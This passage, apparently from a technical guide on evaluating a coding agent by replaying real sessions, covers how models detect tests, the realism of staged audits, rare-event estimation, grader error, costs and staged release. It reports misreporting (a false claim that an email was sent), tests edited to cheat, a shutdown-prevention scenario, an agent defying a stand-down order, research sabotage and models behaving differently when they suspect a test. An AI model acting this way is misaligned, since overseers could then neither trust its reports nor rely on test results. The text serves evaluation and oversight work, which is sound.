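| Paired comparison | A model reads a test and a real session and picks the real one | Depends on which real sessions are in the pairs |

The suspicion a model voices gives a lower bound on its awareness of being tested, and its ability to identify a test when asked is probably close to an upper bound. The gap between them can be wide. In one experiment in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, researchers made staged tests of Claude Opus 4.7 more realistic. Its average score for voiced suspicion fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%, so anyone who only searched its reasoning would have thought the problem was gone. But in paired comparisons, the model still picked out the test about 89% of the time.

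Measuring how often a model says it suspects a test requires access to its reasoning. Souly and colleagues found no instance of GPT-5 mentioning a test, but they couldn't read its full reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reasoning they could read, mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of cases. The company may face the same limit if its model's developer hides the reasoning. Mentioning a test also doesn't mean the model believes it is in one, since models often raised the possibility and then carried on as though the situation was real.

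How accurately suspicion is measured also depends on the grader. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, a person rated 65 transcripts for stated suspicion of being tested. The averaged scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the person's ratings. GPT-5.4's correlation was only 0.25, and fell to 0.16 when it scored about forty traits at once. The company should use a strong grader that looks only for suspicion, and check its scores against a sample that people have read.

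When a model is asked directly whether it is being tested, its answer can depend on how the question is worded. On two sets of test tasks in *EvalDetectBench*, GPT-5.4 almost never gave the "test" answer when asked about the motivation behind the interaction. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from real use, it called more than 89% of them tests. The researchers therefore choose up to five questions for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts to find the combination that works best. A fixed set of questions made some models look less able to tell tests from real use.

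*EvalDetectBench* reports its results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the question raises the suspicion score of every transcript by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC don't change.

Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 across 746 transcripts. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best. A newer model may therefore identify a sandbox as a test when its predecessor did not, which is a problem for a method meant to compare the two.

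### OpenAI's measurements on chats

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's test awareness in real ChatGPT traffic, replays of that traffic, and traditional tests, which included scheming and reward-hacking scenarios, exam questions and coding tasks. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and classified it as real or as a test. Other graders searched the original model's reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test and for metagaming, meaning reasoning about oversight.

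| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic. This puts the share of replays classified as tests between about 2% and 14%, far below the 98.9% for traditional tests. Graders also more often judged that awareness had affected the model's decisions in the alignment tests than in the replays.

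The classifier seemed to rely mostly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

This is strong evidence that chat replays avoid most of the problem, but three features of the study made the test harder to recognise than it would be for the company's agent. First, everything before the last response was real, while an agent replay may add dozens of tool results, any of which could reveal the test. Second, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, and a new model might notice that it didn't write the earlier turns. Third, the study used ordinary chats, while an agent can inspect the computer environment it works in. The classifier also recognised nearly all the coding tests, so agentic work doesn't hide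 a test by itself.

### Two attempts to re-create coding sessions

Souly and colleagues studied agents directly, using the re-runs of their staff's Claude Code tasks described earlier. In these re-runs, which imitated Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 played the user and invented the tool results. The researchers then showed Claude models a re-run beside a real session. The best model, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, picked out the re-run 62% of the time, and most of the models did worse than chance.

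The same environment was less convincing for suspicious tasks. The researchers asked models to help with safety research at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage it. Every model that compared these runs with real sessions found the scenarios more like tests, often because the stakes were so high. A grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and found only false alarms, usually because the model had a reasonable excuse for a poor choice.

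The study found no confirmed sabotage, but it used scenarios that the models could recognise as tests. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody would catch it.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, from September 2026, is less encouraging. It tries to improve tests in Petri, in which one model, the auditor, stages a scenario for another. The study adds two methods:

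- **Critique refinement.** The auditor drafts its next message or tool result. A copy of the model under test explains what looks fake about it, and the auditor revises the draft. The copy then picks whichever version looks more like real use. This can repeat several times at every step.
- **A real harness.** The model under test runs inside the actual Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI software. The researchers intercept its requests, so the auditor still controls what the model sees.

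The researchers measure the result with realism win rate, a metric from Kissane and colleagues. It is the share of paired comparisons in which a judge mistakes the staged session for the real one, so 50% means the judge can't tell them apart.

The researchers tried both methods on the 50 re-created Claude Code sessions and compared each re-creation with its original. Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model, and the real harness raised it for three of the four models. Even so, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 with the better of the two methods. Combining the methods didn't reliably help.

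### Why the results differ

The two numbers are on different scales. An accuracy of 62% corresponds to a win rate of 38%, because the judge chose the staged session in the other 38% of comparisons. A win rate below 20% means an accuracy above 80%. The September result is therefore clearly worse, though the gap is smaller than it first appears.

Souly and colleagues also tested different models, Claude models up to a preview of Opus 4.5, while the newer study tested later ones. When the newer study compared unimproved re-creations with all 50 real sessions, the win rate was 46.9% for Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, and 14.1% for Opus 4.8. Each model judged sessions in which it had acted, so part of the gap may come from how the models acted rather than how well they could tell re-creations from real sessions.

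The win rate also depends on which real sessions the re-creations are compared with. With critique refinement, Sonnet 4.6's re-creations had a win rate of 33.1% against all 50 real sessions, but under 20% against the original session for the same task. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 27.1% and under 20%. The re-creations and judges were the same in both comparisons. When both transcripts cover the same task, differences in subject can't distract the judge from what looks fake.

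Souly and colleagues paired transcripts from two datasets and don't report matching them by task, which may have made their re-runs look more convincing. All their real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged re-runs it had generated itself. The later study gave its auditor only the first user message, rather than a summary of the whole task, so the auditor had to guess more.

The matched comparison is the better guide for the repository, because a replay shares its task with the session it came from. A replay should also look more realistic than the material in either study, because it keeps the real history, files and commands, while nearly everything after the opening request was invented in both studies. With a recent model, though, the company should measure this rather than assume it.

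### What more realistic tests bring out

Making a test more realistic can change how a model behaves as well as how much it suspects it is being tested. In the main experiment of the September study, four models each went through about 148 audits with and without critique refinement. The average score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. For three of the models, the table shows how many audits scored at least 5 out of 10 on the type of behaviour that changed most.

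| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary audits | More realistic audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Going along with a harmful request that looks legitimate | 4 | 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | Misreporting during long agent tasks | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | Taking drastic action that nobody asked for | 13 | 5 |

The result for Opus 4.8 is the most relevant to the company because it resembles a false test report. In one audit, Opus told a director that a compliance notice had gone to two named people, but it had no email tool and had only written a file. Opus had fewer chances to make this kind of false claim in the ordinary audits because they were shorter and offered fewer tools.

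These shifts may not be due to awareness, because the audits had also changed. The more realistic audits were longer, put less pressure on the model and introduced harmful requests more gradually. For Opus 4.8, the share of audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 6% to 46%. A longer job gives a model more opportunities to misreport its work, whether or not it is aware of the test.

Kissane and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the temptation to cheat the same while making the surroundings more realistic. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a coding task with a test that no correct code could pass, and told it not to change the tests. Using real codebases, system prompts and tool definitions raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which Sonnet cheated, for instance by editing the tests, didn't change significantly. This is some evidence that the surroundings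 mattered little to this model. However, the judge could still identify about two-thirds of the improved audits, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

They also tried a scenario in which the model could prevent its own shutdown. Using real codebases and prompts left the win rate near zero, since a better sandbox helps little when the task itself looks suspicious. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

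### Artefact or lost trigger

The September study reports that measured sabotage in *Gram* (2026) fell to near zero when the environments were more realistic and there were fewer nudges to misbehave. *Gram*, a study by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, used a similar auditing framework on Gemini agents.

The earlier sabotage may have occurred only because the agents recognised that the scenario was staged and played along, or because they followed nudges that real users would never give. If so, the lower number is the better estimate of what they would do in deployment.

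The other reading is that the agent sabotages its work only in a particular situation, which the more realistic test no longer includes. The risk would then be unchanged. Because *Gram* changed both the realism and the nudges, we can't tell from the drop as described which reading is right.

The September study gives a clear example of a lost trigger. GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a simulated power station and could alert the regulator. In the ordinary audit, it found falsified readings and sent an alert, and later overrode an order to stand down after learning that the company was about to submit false figures. In the realistic version, no emission limit had been broken, the plant manager was reachable and nobody ordered GPT-5.5 to stand down. It raised one authorised alert and left the remaining questions to management.

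This audit can't show whether GPT-5.5 would still defy an order, because the model never received one. Sonnet 4.6's realistic version did reach a crisis in which every manager was unreachable, and Sonnet notified the regulator. GPT-5.5 showed restraint under comparable temptation in some of its other audits, so the absence of a trigger doesn't explain the whole decline.

The distinction matters for the company because a rate combines how often a situation arises with what the agent does in it:

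$$r = P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{misbehaviour} \mid \text{trigger})$$

if the agent never misbehaves without the trigger. Suppose a situation that tempts the agent to fake a test result arises in one session in 5,000, and the agent gives in 40% of the time. The overall rate is 8 in 100,000. A replay of 1,000 sessions would probably contain no such situation and so find nothing, even though the agent often misbehaves when tempted.

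The company can distinguish between the two readings by adding the trigger to a real history. *LURE* (Ivanov and Africa, 2026), a method mentioned in the September study, replays real agent sessions and adds a test request at the end. The company could restart a September session and add a user request to fix a test that no correct code can pass. If the agent fakes the result there but not in ordinary replays, the behaviour is real but its trigger is rare. If the agent behaves well with the trigger present, the laboratory result looks more like an artefact, unless the added request made the agent suspect it was being tested.

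### Checks for the company's replays

The company can start with the same-model replays it already uses to check its sandbox. If the old model's reasoning mentions being tested in 2% of these replays but only 0.1% of live sessions, something in the sandbox is probably revealing the test. The replays that mention it will often show what the model noticed, such as a missing network connection or a wrong date.

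The company should then replay the same sessions with the new model. If the new model is more suspicious than the old one, it may be better at spotting the sandbox, more inclined to mention tests in general, or reacting to a history that another model wrote. A few sessions from an early trial of the new model would help separate these explanations, because it would have written that history itself.

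Runs in which the model mentions a test should stay in the sample. A company that repeats these runs until the model shows no suspicion, without disclosing it, would make its sandbox appear more convincing than it is. In Petri, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try again if the model becomes suspicious, so Souly and colleagues report suspicion in the final version of the conversation separately from suspicion in any version.

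Next, the company should run a detection test for every condition it compares. With the factorial design from earlier, that means synthetic prompts and replays, fresh and aged, for the organism and its control. Several details affect the result:

- One detector should judge all the conditions, because an organism's training may have damaged its ability to answer.
- The detector should see a copy of the transcript after the run has finished, so that the question can't influence the agent.
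- The real sessions should cover the same tasks and come from the same model family. All six judges in one *EvalDetectBench* experiment found sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.
- The transcripts should be of similar length. When Kissane and colleagues asked a judge to find one test among many chats, it sometimes pointed to the test's unusual length.

If the detector identifies the synthetic prompts as tests far more easily than the replays, the company can't attribute the whole difference in behaviour to the histories. It can make the synthetic prompts more realistic, for instance by basing them on real tasks, or report test awareness as a possible explanation.

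The company can also compare misbehaviour between runs whose starting points look equally like a test. In this invented example, it replays 2,000 sessions twice, once with the agent's aged memory and once with the memory cleared. Before each run, a detector rates how much the starting point looks like a test.

| Runs with misbehaviour (invented) | Aged memory | Cleared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Low suspicion | 63 of 1,800 (3.5%) | 42 of 1,200 (3.5%) |
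| High suspicion | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 4 of 800 (0.5%) |
| All runs | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) | 46 of 2,000 (2.3%) |

Misbehaviour is 0.9 percentage points higher overall with aged memory than with cleared memory, but the rates are identical within each level of suspicion. The overall difference arises because clearing the memory made more starting points look staged, and the agent behaved better in those. From the overall figure alone, the company would have attributed the difference to the notes instead of its sandbox.

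Rating how suspicious each starting point looks before the run is better than sorting runs by what the model says during them. An agent that is about to cheat may be more likely to think about who is watching, so the suspicion it voices can result from the planned misbehaviour. OpenAI's check on GPT-6 Astra has this weakness because it left out tasks where either model showed signs of awareness, but it is still worth doing. Even ratings made in advance can mislead if suspicious-looking sessions offer fewer opportunities to misbehave.

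The company can avoid most of these problems with an experiment in which it adds a sentence to some replays saying that the session is a test and leaves the others unchanged. If false reports drop from 3% to 0.5%, the agent's behaviour clearly depends on whether it believes it is being tested, and even small flaws in the sandbox could matter. If the rate hardly changes, awareness is a less likely explanation for differences between conditions. The result isn't conclusive, since an agent may react differently to being told about a test than to suspecting one. If the company controls the weights of a model organism, researchers can instead alter the internal signals associated with test awareness. *EvalDetectBench* cites several studies in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour.

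The experiment also helps with a weakness of the detection tests, which assume that the model answers honestly. According to *EvalDetectBench*, nobody has tested that assumption. A model that recognised the sandbox but said it looked real would pass every detection test, but the announcement could still reveal that it behaves differently when it knows it is being tested.

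## How many replays are needed and what they cost

Controls, same-model replays and detection tests all multiply the number of runs. The number the company needs depends mainly on how rare a behaviour it wants to catch. A few hundred replays will usually reveal a false test report that occurs in 1 session in 50, but ordinary replays can't realistically catch a failure that occurs in 1 session in 10 million.

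Whether such a rare failure matters depends on how much the model is used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurred once in 10 million messages would happen about 250 times a day. The company's agent, at 10,000 sessions a month, would take more than 80 years to run 10 million sessions. A failure that occurred once in 100,000 sessions would happen about every ten months, often enough to be worth looking for if it deletes a database.

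### When the replays find nothing

If a behaviour has rate p, the chance that n independent replays all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 120,000 clean replays, the size of OpenAI's Codex sample, the company could be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.5 per 100,000.

That bound assumes that the replays are independent and that the grader catches every case. With the design effect of 2.9 from the earlier example, 120,000 branches are equivalent to about 41,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to 7 per 100,000. If the grader also catches only 45% of cases, the bound rises to 16 per 100,000.

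### OpenAI's threshold for new behaviours

Looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet takes more data. Williams and colleagues preregistered a third hypothesis, that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a detectable rate. They tested it on about 700,000 real conversations from after the release, so the detectable rate applies to live traffic rather than replays.

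They assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times. They also assumed at most 10 new behaviours and accepted a 5% chance of missing any that was above the threshold. Each behaviour therefore gets a tenth of that error budget, and the threshold θ is the smallest rate for which

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10] \le \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.005$$

The chance of seeing fewer than 10 cases of a behaviour falls to 0.5% when about 20 are expected. The threshold is therefore 20 in 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. The rule of three would give 0.4 per 100,000 for the same sample. OpenAI's figure is nearly seven times higher because OpenAI requires ten cases instead of one and allows for ten behaviours.

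The audit found nothing new, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the audit catches any behaviour that occurs at least 10 times. If it caught only behaviours that occur at least 50 times, the threshold would be 10 per 100,000. The only evidence of its sensitivity is the calculator-hacking case described earlier.

### Measuring a rate or a change

Finding one case takes far fewer replays than measuring how often the behaviour occurs. The relative uncertainty of a rare rate is roughly 1/√K, where K is the number of cases found, so the company needs about 100 cases to know a rate to within 20%. To compare rates r₁ and r₂ in two separate groups, it needs roughly

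$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{r_1(1 - r_1) + r_2(1 - r_2)}{(r_1 - r_2)^2}$$

replays in each group. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True rate | Replays for a 95% chance of at least one case | Replays to measure the rate to within 20% | Replays per version to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,500 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 | 23,500 |
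| 5 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 1.9 million | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 960 million | 236 million |

The claim about false test reports is much easier to test, because it concerns a difference of 2 percentage points. If the control gives false reports 1% of the time and the organism 3%, about 770 replays of each are enough. Pairing the runs, as described earlier, usually reduces this number.

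### Grader errors at low rates

Suppose the agent misbehaves in 5 of every 100,000 replays, and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones, or about 100. Even if the grader catches all 5 real cases, fewer than 1 flag in 20 is real, and the measured rate of misbehavior is about 21 times the true rate. Running more replays doesn't help, because they add false alarms in the same proportion.

Subtracting the expected false alarms is difficult. Estimating the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 1 per 100,000 would take about 10 million outputs that the company already knew to be clean. Comparing two versions cancels the false alarms only on average. With 100,000 replays of each, chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 15, enough to hide a doubling from 5 real cases to 10.

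Some graders must be much better than this. Williams and colleagues' grader flagged evaluation awareness in 2.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, so it raised at most about 2 false alarms per 100,000 responses on that traffic. They report no error rates for their graders, however, so many of those flags could still be wrong.

The usual remedy is two-stage review, in which a cheap grader reads every run and a stronger one rereads whatever the first one flags. A person then reads the runs that both flagged. Suppose the cheap grader catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, while the stronger one catches 90% and wrongly confirms 2%. For 100,000 replays containing 5 real cases:

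| Stage | Real cases left | False alarms left | Time for a person to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cheap grader | 4.75 | 1,000 | 335 hours |
| After the stronger grader | 4.3 | 20 | 8 hours |

The review times assume 20 minutes per run, which may be too short for an agent that made 300 tool calls. If reviewers cost $100 an hour, the second stage cuts the cost of human review from about $33,500 to $800.

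The calculation also assumes that the two graders make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models that misclassify the same ambiguous runs, far more than 20 false alarms will reach the person. People still need to check the final flags in any case, because every sabotage flag that reviewers checked in the UK AI Security Institute's study was a false alarm.

At this rate, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged runs would have less than a 1% chance of containing a missed case, so the company will learn more from the positive controls described earlier than from reading such a sample.

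### Rare histories

Some behaviours are rare because the situation that triggers them is rare. Stratified sampling with reweighting, introduced earlier, lets the company replay more of those situations without distorting the overall rate. For a fixed number of replays, the estimate is most precise if each group's share is proportional to

$$W_k \sqrt{r_k (1 - r_k)}$$

where W is the group's share of real work and r its rate of misbehaviour.

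In an invented example, 2% of prefixes involve production credentials, and the agent misbehaves after 200 in 100,000 of these and 1 in 100,000 of the rest. A uniform sample of 100,000 prefixes would contain about 5 cases. With the same total number of replays, the formula assigns about 22,400 to the prefixes with credentials, which should produce 45 cases there. After reweighting, the estimate is as precise as one from a uniform sample of about 310,000.

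The gain is only threefold, despite nine times as many cases, because most work is still outside the small group. The company would expect less than one case among the other 77,600 replays. Even if it found none, by the rule of three, work outside the small group could still contribute as much as 3.8 per 100,000 to the overall rate.

The company also has to guess the rates before it can allocate the replays. A small pilot with the model organism could show which situations bring out the trait, although different situations may bring it out in the production model.

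### Rare outputs

A model can also misbehave in only a few of many replays of the same history. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A single replay of a history would usually miss a response this rare.

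Angell and colleagues reduce the number of attempts with importance sampling. They generate answers with an unsafe version of the model and give each answer a weight to correct for the switch:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, g(x_i)$$

Here p(x) is the probability that the model under test would write answer x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would, and g is again the grader's label. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and those 50 have an average weight of 0.0005. The estimated rate for the model under test is then 50 × 0.0005 / 500, or 5 per 100,000.

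They make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, and mention fine-tuning as an alternative. A model organism could therefore also serve as the unsafe version. Their method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

This is an impressive saving, but the tests covered only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which the company doesn't have for a hosted model. A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for similar ones, since ordinary rewording sometimes changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

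Long agent runs can also make the weights extremely variable. A run's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens, so small differences at each token can build up, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at every token, in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. A few runs could then determine the whole estimate.

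Yang and colleagues train the unsafe version's weights while limiting how far it moves from the original. They report an average efficiency gain of over 800 times, including training, for events that depend on particular tokens appearing and have rates below 1 in 10 million. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates fell within about a factor of 16 of the true rate, which is precise enough to tell 1 in 10 million from 1 in 1,000. However, the largest model they tested has only 2.6 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on six-week agent histories.

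The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues does not need an unsafe version of the model. It pauses a batch of partial answers at set points, copies the ones that seem likely to lead to the rare event, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. For a toxic story that a small model wrote about once in 80,000 attempts, the method was roughly twice as efficient as ordinary sampling when it used good signals to choose which answers to copy. It was less efficient than ordinary sampling when it chose them by the toxicity score of the unfinished story.

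The samples remain valid if the definition of misbehaviour changes. In another test, where Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cut-off after sampling, their best-performing versions stayed within about 2% of the reference rate, while two methods based on a biased model were off by around 60%. Copying promising partial runs would also suit a sandbox that already takes snapshots, but nobody seems to have tried it on replayed agent work.

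*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) instead scores each test query by how likely it is to bring out the behaviour, fits a line through the ten highest scores, and extrapolates to the number of queries expected in deployment. This takes little compute, but the forecast depends on which ten queries happen to score highest.

### One failure in 10 million

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would appear an average of 0.1 times in one million uniform replays, so there is about a 90% chance of seeing none. Seeing none would only put an upper bound of 3 per million on the rate, 30 times the true rate.

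The methods above help if the company can guess which histories are dangerous, or if the failure is an unlikely response to a history the company already has. They don't help if the failure occurs only in situations missing from the records. Williams and colleagues make this point about risks that arise from a new model's new abilities. The company still needs hand-written tests for those risks.

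### A budget for 10,000 branches

Suppose the company restarts 10,000 branches from prefixes of 200,000 tokens each. Running one step on every branch takes 2 billion input tokens, which cost about $8,000 at the $4 per million that Anthropic's *Pricing* lists for Claude Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026. An agent sends its whole context to the model at every step, so without caching, 50 steps per branch would take 100 billion input tokens for the prefixes alone, or $400,000.

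Prompt caching makes this much cheaper, because the provider keeps the processed prefix for a short time. For Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens and rereading it costs $0.20. Storing the prefixes once and rereading them 49 times costs

$$2{,}000 \times \$5 + 49 \times 2{,}000 \times \$0.20 = \$29{,}600$$

where 2,000 is the number of millions of tokens.

The context also grows. If each step adds 500 tokens of output and 1,500 tokens of tool results, storing and rereading everything costs about $39,200. The rest of this budget uses invented but plausible quantities.

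| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Cached, growing by 2,000 tokens a step | $39,200 |
| Output | 500 tokens a step at $20 per million | $5,000 |
| Tool simulator | 10 calls per run by Sonnet 5.5, each reading 20,000 tokens and writing 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Graders | Opus 5.5 at batch prices, once for misbehaviour and once for suspicion of a test | $4,300 |
| Containers | One hour per run at $0.05 | $500 |
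| Storage | 5 GB per branch for a month at $0.02 per GB | $1,000 |
| Human review | 100 flagged runs at 20 minutes each and $100 an hour | $3,300 |
| Engineering | Two people for three months at $20,000 a month each | $120,000 |
| Total | | $178,300 |

Engineering is about two-thirds of the total, so the first study is by far the most expensive. The table covers one condition, and a control or a second model adds about $57,000 if it uses the same snapshots.

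Context and output would cost about $213,000 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $44,200 with Opus 5.5. For Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the input and cache rates double once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, which happens at step 38 in these runs.

### Where to save

Stopping each replay after one step saves the most money. Single steps also suit batch processing, which halves Anthropic's prices but returns answers more slowly (OpenAI gives the same discount on Astra). The model cost falls from $44,200 to about $4,050. For about $48,600, the company could run 120,000 single steps and, if none showed a rare behaviour, put an upper bound of 2.5 per 100,000 on its rate. With 10,000 runs of 50 steps, the bound would be 30 per 100,000 if none showed the behaviour. But single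 steps miss what the agent later tells the user.

A good compromise is to run the first step of every branch, then continue all the branches where that step looks suspicious and a random tenth of the rest. Each branch in that tenth counts ten times in the estimate. This works badly if the misbehaviour usually begins with a step that looks innocent, because the estimate will then depend mostly on a few heavily weighted runs.

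Running several branches from one prefix spreads the cost of storing it, but the results are less independent. If a new prefix costs an extra $c_{\text{prefix}}$, each run from it costs $c_{\text{run}}$, and two runs from the same prefix have correlation ρ, the most efficient number of runs per prefix is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prefix}}}{c_{\text{run}}} \times \frac{1 - \rho}{\rho}}$$

With a correlation of 0.1 and the Opus prices, this gives one or two runs per prefix for 50-step runs and about 13 for single steps. The runs have to start close together, because the cache expires after five minutes without use. If it expires during a slow test suite, storing the prefix again costs at least $1. Keeping the cache for an hour costs about 90 cents more per run, so it saves money if most runs would otherwise lose the cache once.

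Using a weaker grader saves little when the company tracks only one or two behaviours. Opus 5.5 could grade all 10,000 runs for about $2,100 per behaviour at batch prices. Claude Haiku 5.5 could do it for about $500, or about $100 if the company trimmed each prompt to under 100,000 tokens, where the price drops to a fifth. But if Haiku wrongly flagged an extra 1% of runs, reviewing them by hand would cost $3,300, more than Haiku saves on one behaviour. With 20 behaviours and a separate grader call for each, Opus would cost about $43,000, and it becomes worthwhile to have a cheaper model screen the runs first.

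Shortening the prefixes would also reduce the cost, but it removes history whose influence the company wants to measure. Shortening them makes sense only if an earlier comparison has shown that the removed part doesn't affect the results.

The company may also have to choose between more runs and more realistic ones. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* compared two ways of spending a similar amount on staged audits. Letting the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 uncovered more concerning behaviour, while refining each step made the audits more realistic. If the agent rarely suspects the sandbox, I'd pay for more runs.

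Before committing to 10,000 branches, the company should run a pilot of 200, which would cost about $900 in context and output. The pilot would measure how many tokens each step adds, how often the cache expires and how many flags are false. If the company wants the option to stop the main study early once the result looks clear, it has to set the stopping rule in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false findings.

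## Releasing in stages and checking the prediction

If the replays look good, the company will want to upgrade its agent, but it will have only a forecast based on requests that people made to the old version. It can check the forecast by giving the new version to a few users first and comparing the actual rate of false test reports with the predicted rate.

### What only live use can show

The forecast can be wrong even if the sandbox is perfect. An upgrade may attract people who aren't in the logs, such as a data team that found the old version too unreliable. Somebody may connect a new tool the week after launch. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that replay would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

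People also adapt to a model. If the new version makes fewer mistakes, engineers may stop checking its reports. Each false report then does more damage, even if the rate of false reports has fallen exactly as predicted.

Users also tend to give better agents longer jobs. If the longest session in September took three hours, no prefix can show what the new version does on its second day of unsupervised work.

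### Four stages

The company can release the new version in four steps.

| Stage | Who is affected | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody | Behaviour on this week's requests | How users react |
| Internal use | A small group of staff | Behaviour with real tools and on long jobs | Rare behaviour and other people's tasks |
| Canary | A small random share of users | Differences from the old version in ordinary work | Very rare or slow harm |
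| Wider release | Everyone | Rare behaviour and new kinds of use | Nothing in principle, but users bear the cost |

In shadow running, the new version receives a copy of each live request and its answer is logged, while the user sees only the old version's answer. The requests are current and can pass through the same serving software as live traffic. That would help with the kind of mismatch that Williams and colleagues suspect caused their largest errors. But two agents can't both edit the real repository, so the new version's tool calls still need a sandbox. The user's next message also responds to the old version's answer, which limits a shadow run to one turn at a time.

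Internal use is the first stage at which the agent can do real damage. In the repository example, the internal users would be the team that maintains the agent. OpenAI uses a similar order, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that document, the risk rises at internal deployment because OpenAI's staff can give the model access to Slack, code and internal infrastructure.

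Staged release predates AI agents. OpenAI (2024) said in a comment to the US government that in 2019 it released GPT-2 as a series of models over time, and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. An agent that runs on a company's servers is easier to withdraw than published weights, which can't be taken back, but the agent's past actions may not be easy to undo.

### What to settle before each stage

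For each stage, the company should write down the predicted rate, the result that would make it pause, how it would roll back, and who decides. Suppose the old version gives false test reports in 1% of sessions, replay predicts the same for the new one, and the company would not accept 3%. An invented plan might look like this:

| Stage | Sessions | Predicted cases | Pause at | Rollback | Who can restart |
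|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 2,000 | 20 | 35 | Stop copying requests | The engineer running the study |
| Internal use | 300 | 3 | 7 | Restore the old version and the old notes | The head of engineering |
| Canary | 1,000 | 10 | 18 | The same, and tell the affected users | A reviewer outside the product team |
| Wider release | 2,500 a week | 25 a week | 40 in any week | The same, with the old version kept ready for two months | The same reviewer |

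Anyone on call should be able to pause a stage, and restarting it should be harder than pausing it. A single serious action by the agent, such as deleting customer data, should be enough reason to pause. The internal stage is too small to settle much by itself, because if the true rate were 3%, the stage would still produce fewer than 7 cases about a fifth of the time.

The plan also has to cover alerts that nobody can interpret quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries. Its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because it stops the activity while people debate what happened. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing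 cost of running the models it covers.

A pause also has to take effect quickly. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a control that, within 35 seconds of an order, stops a research workload from producing more output.

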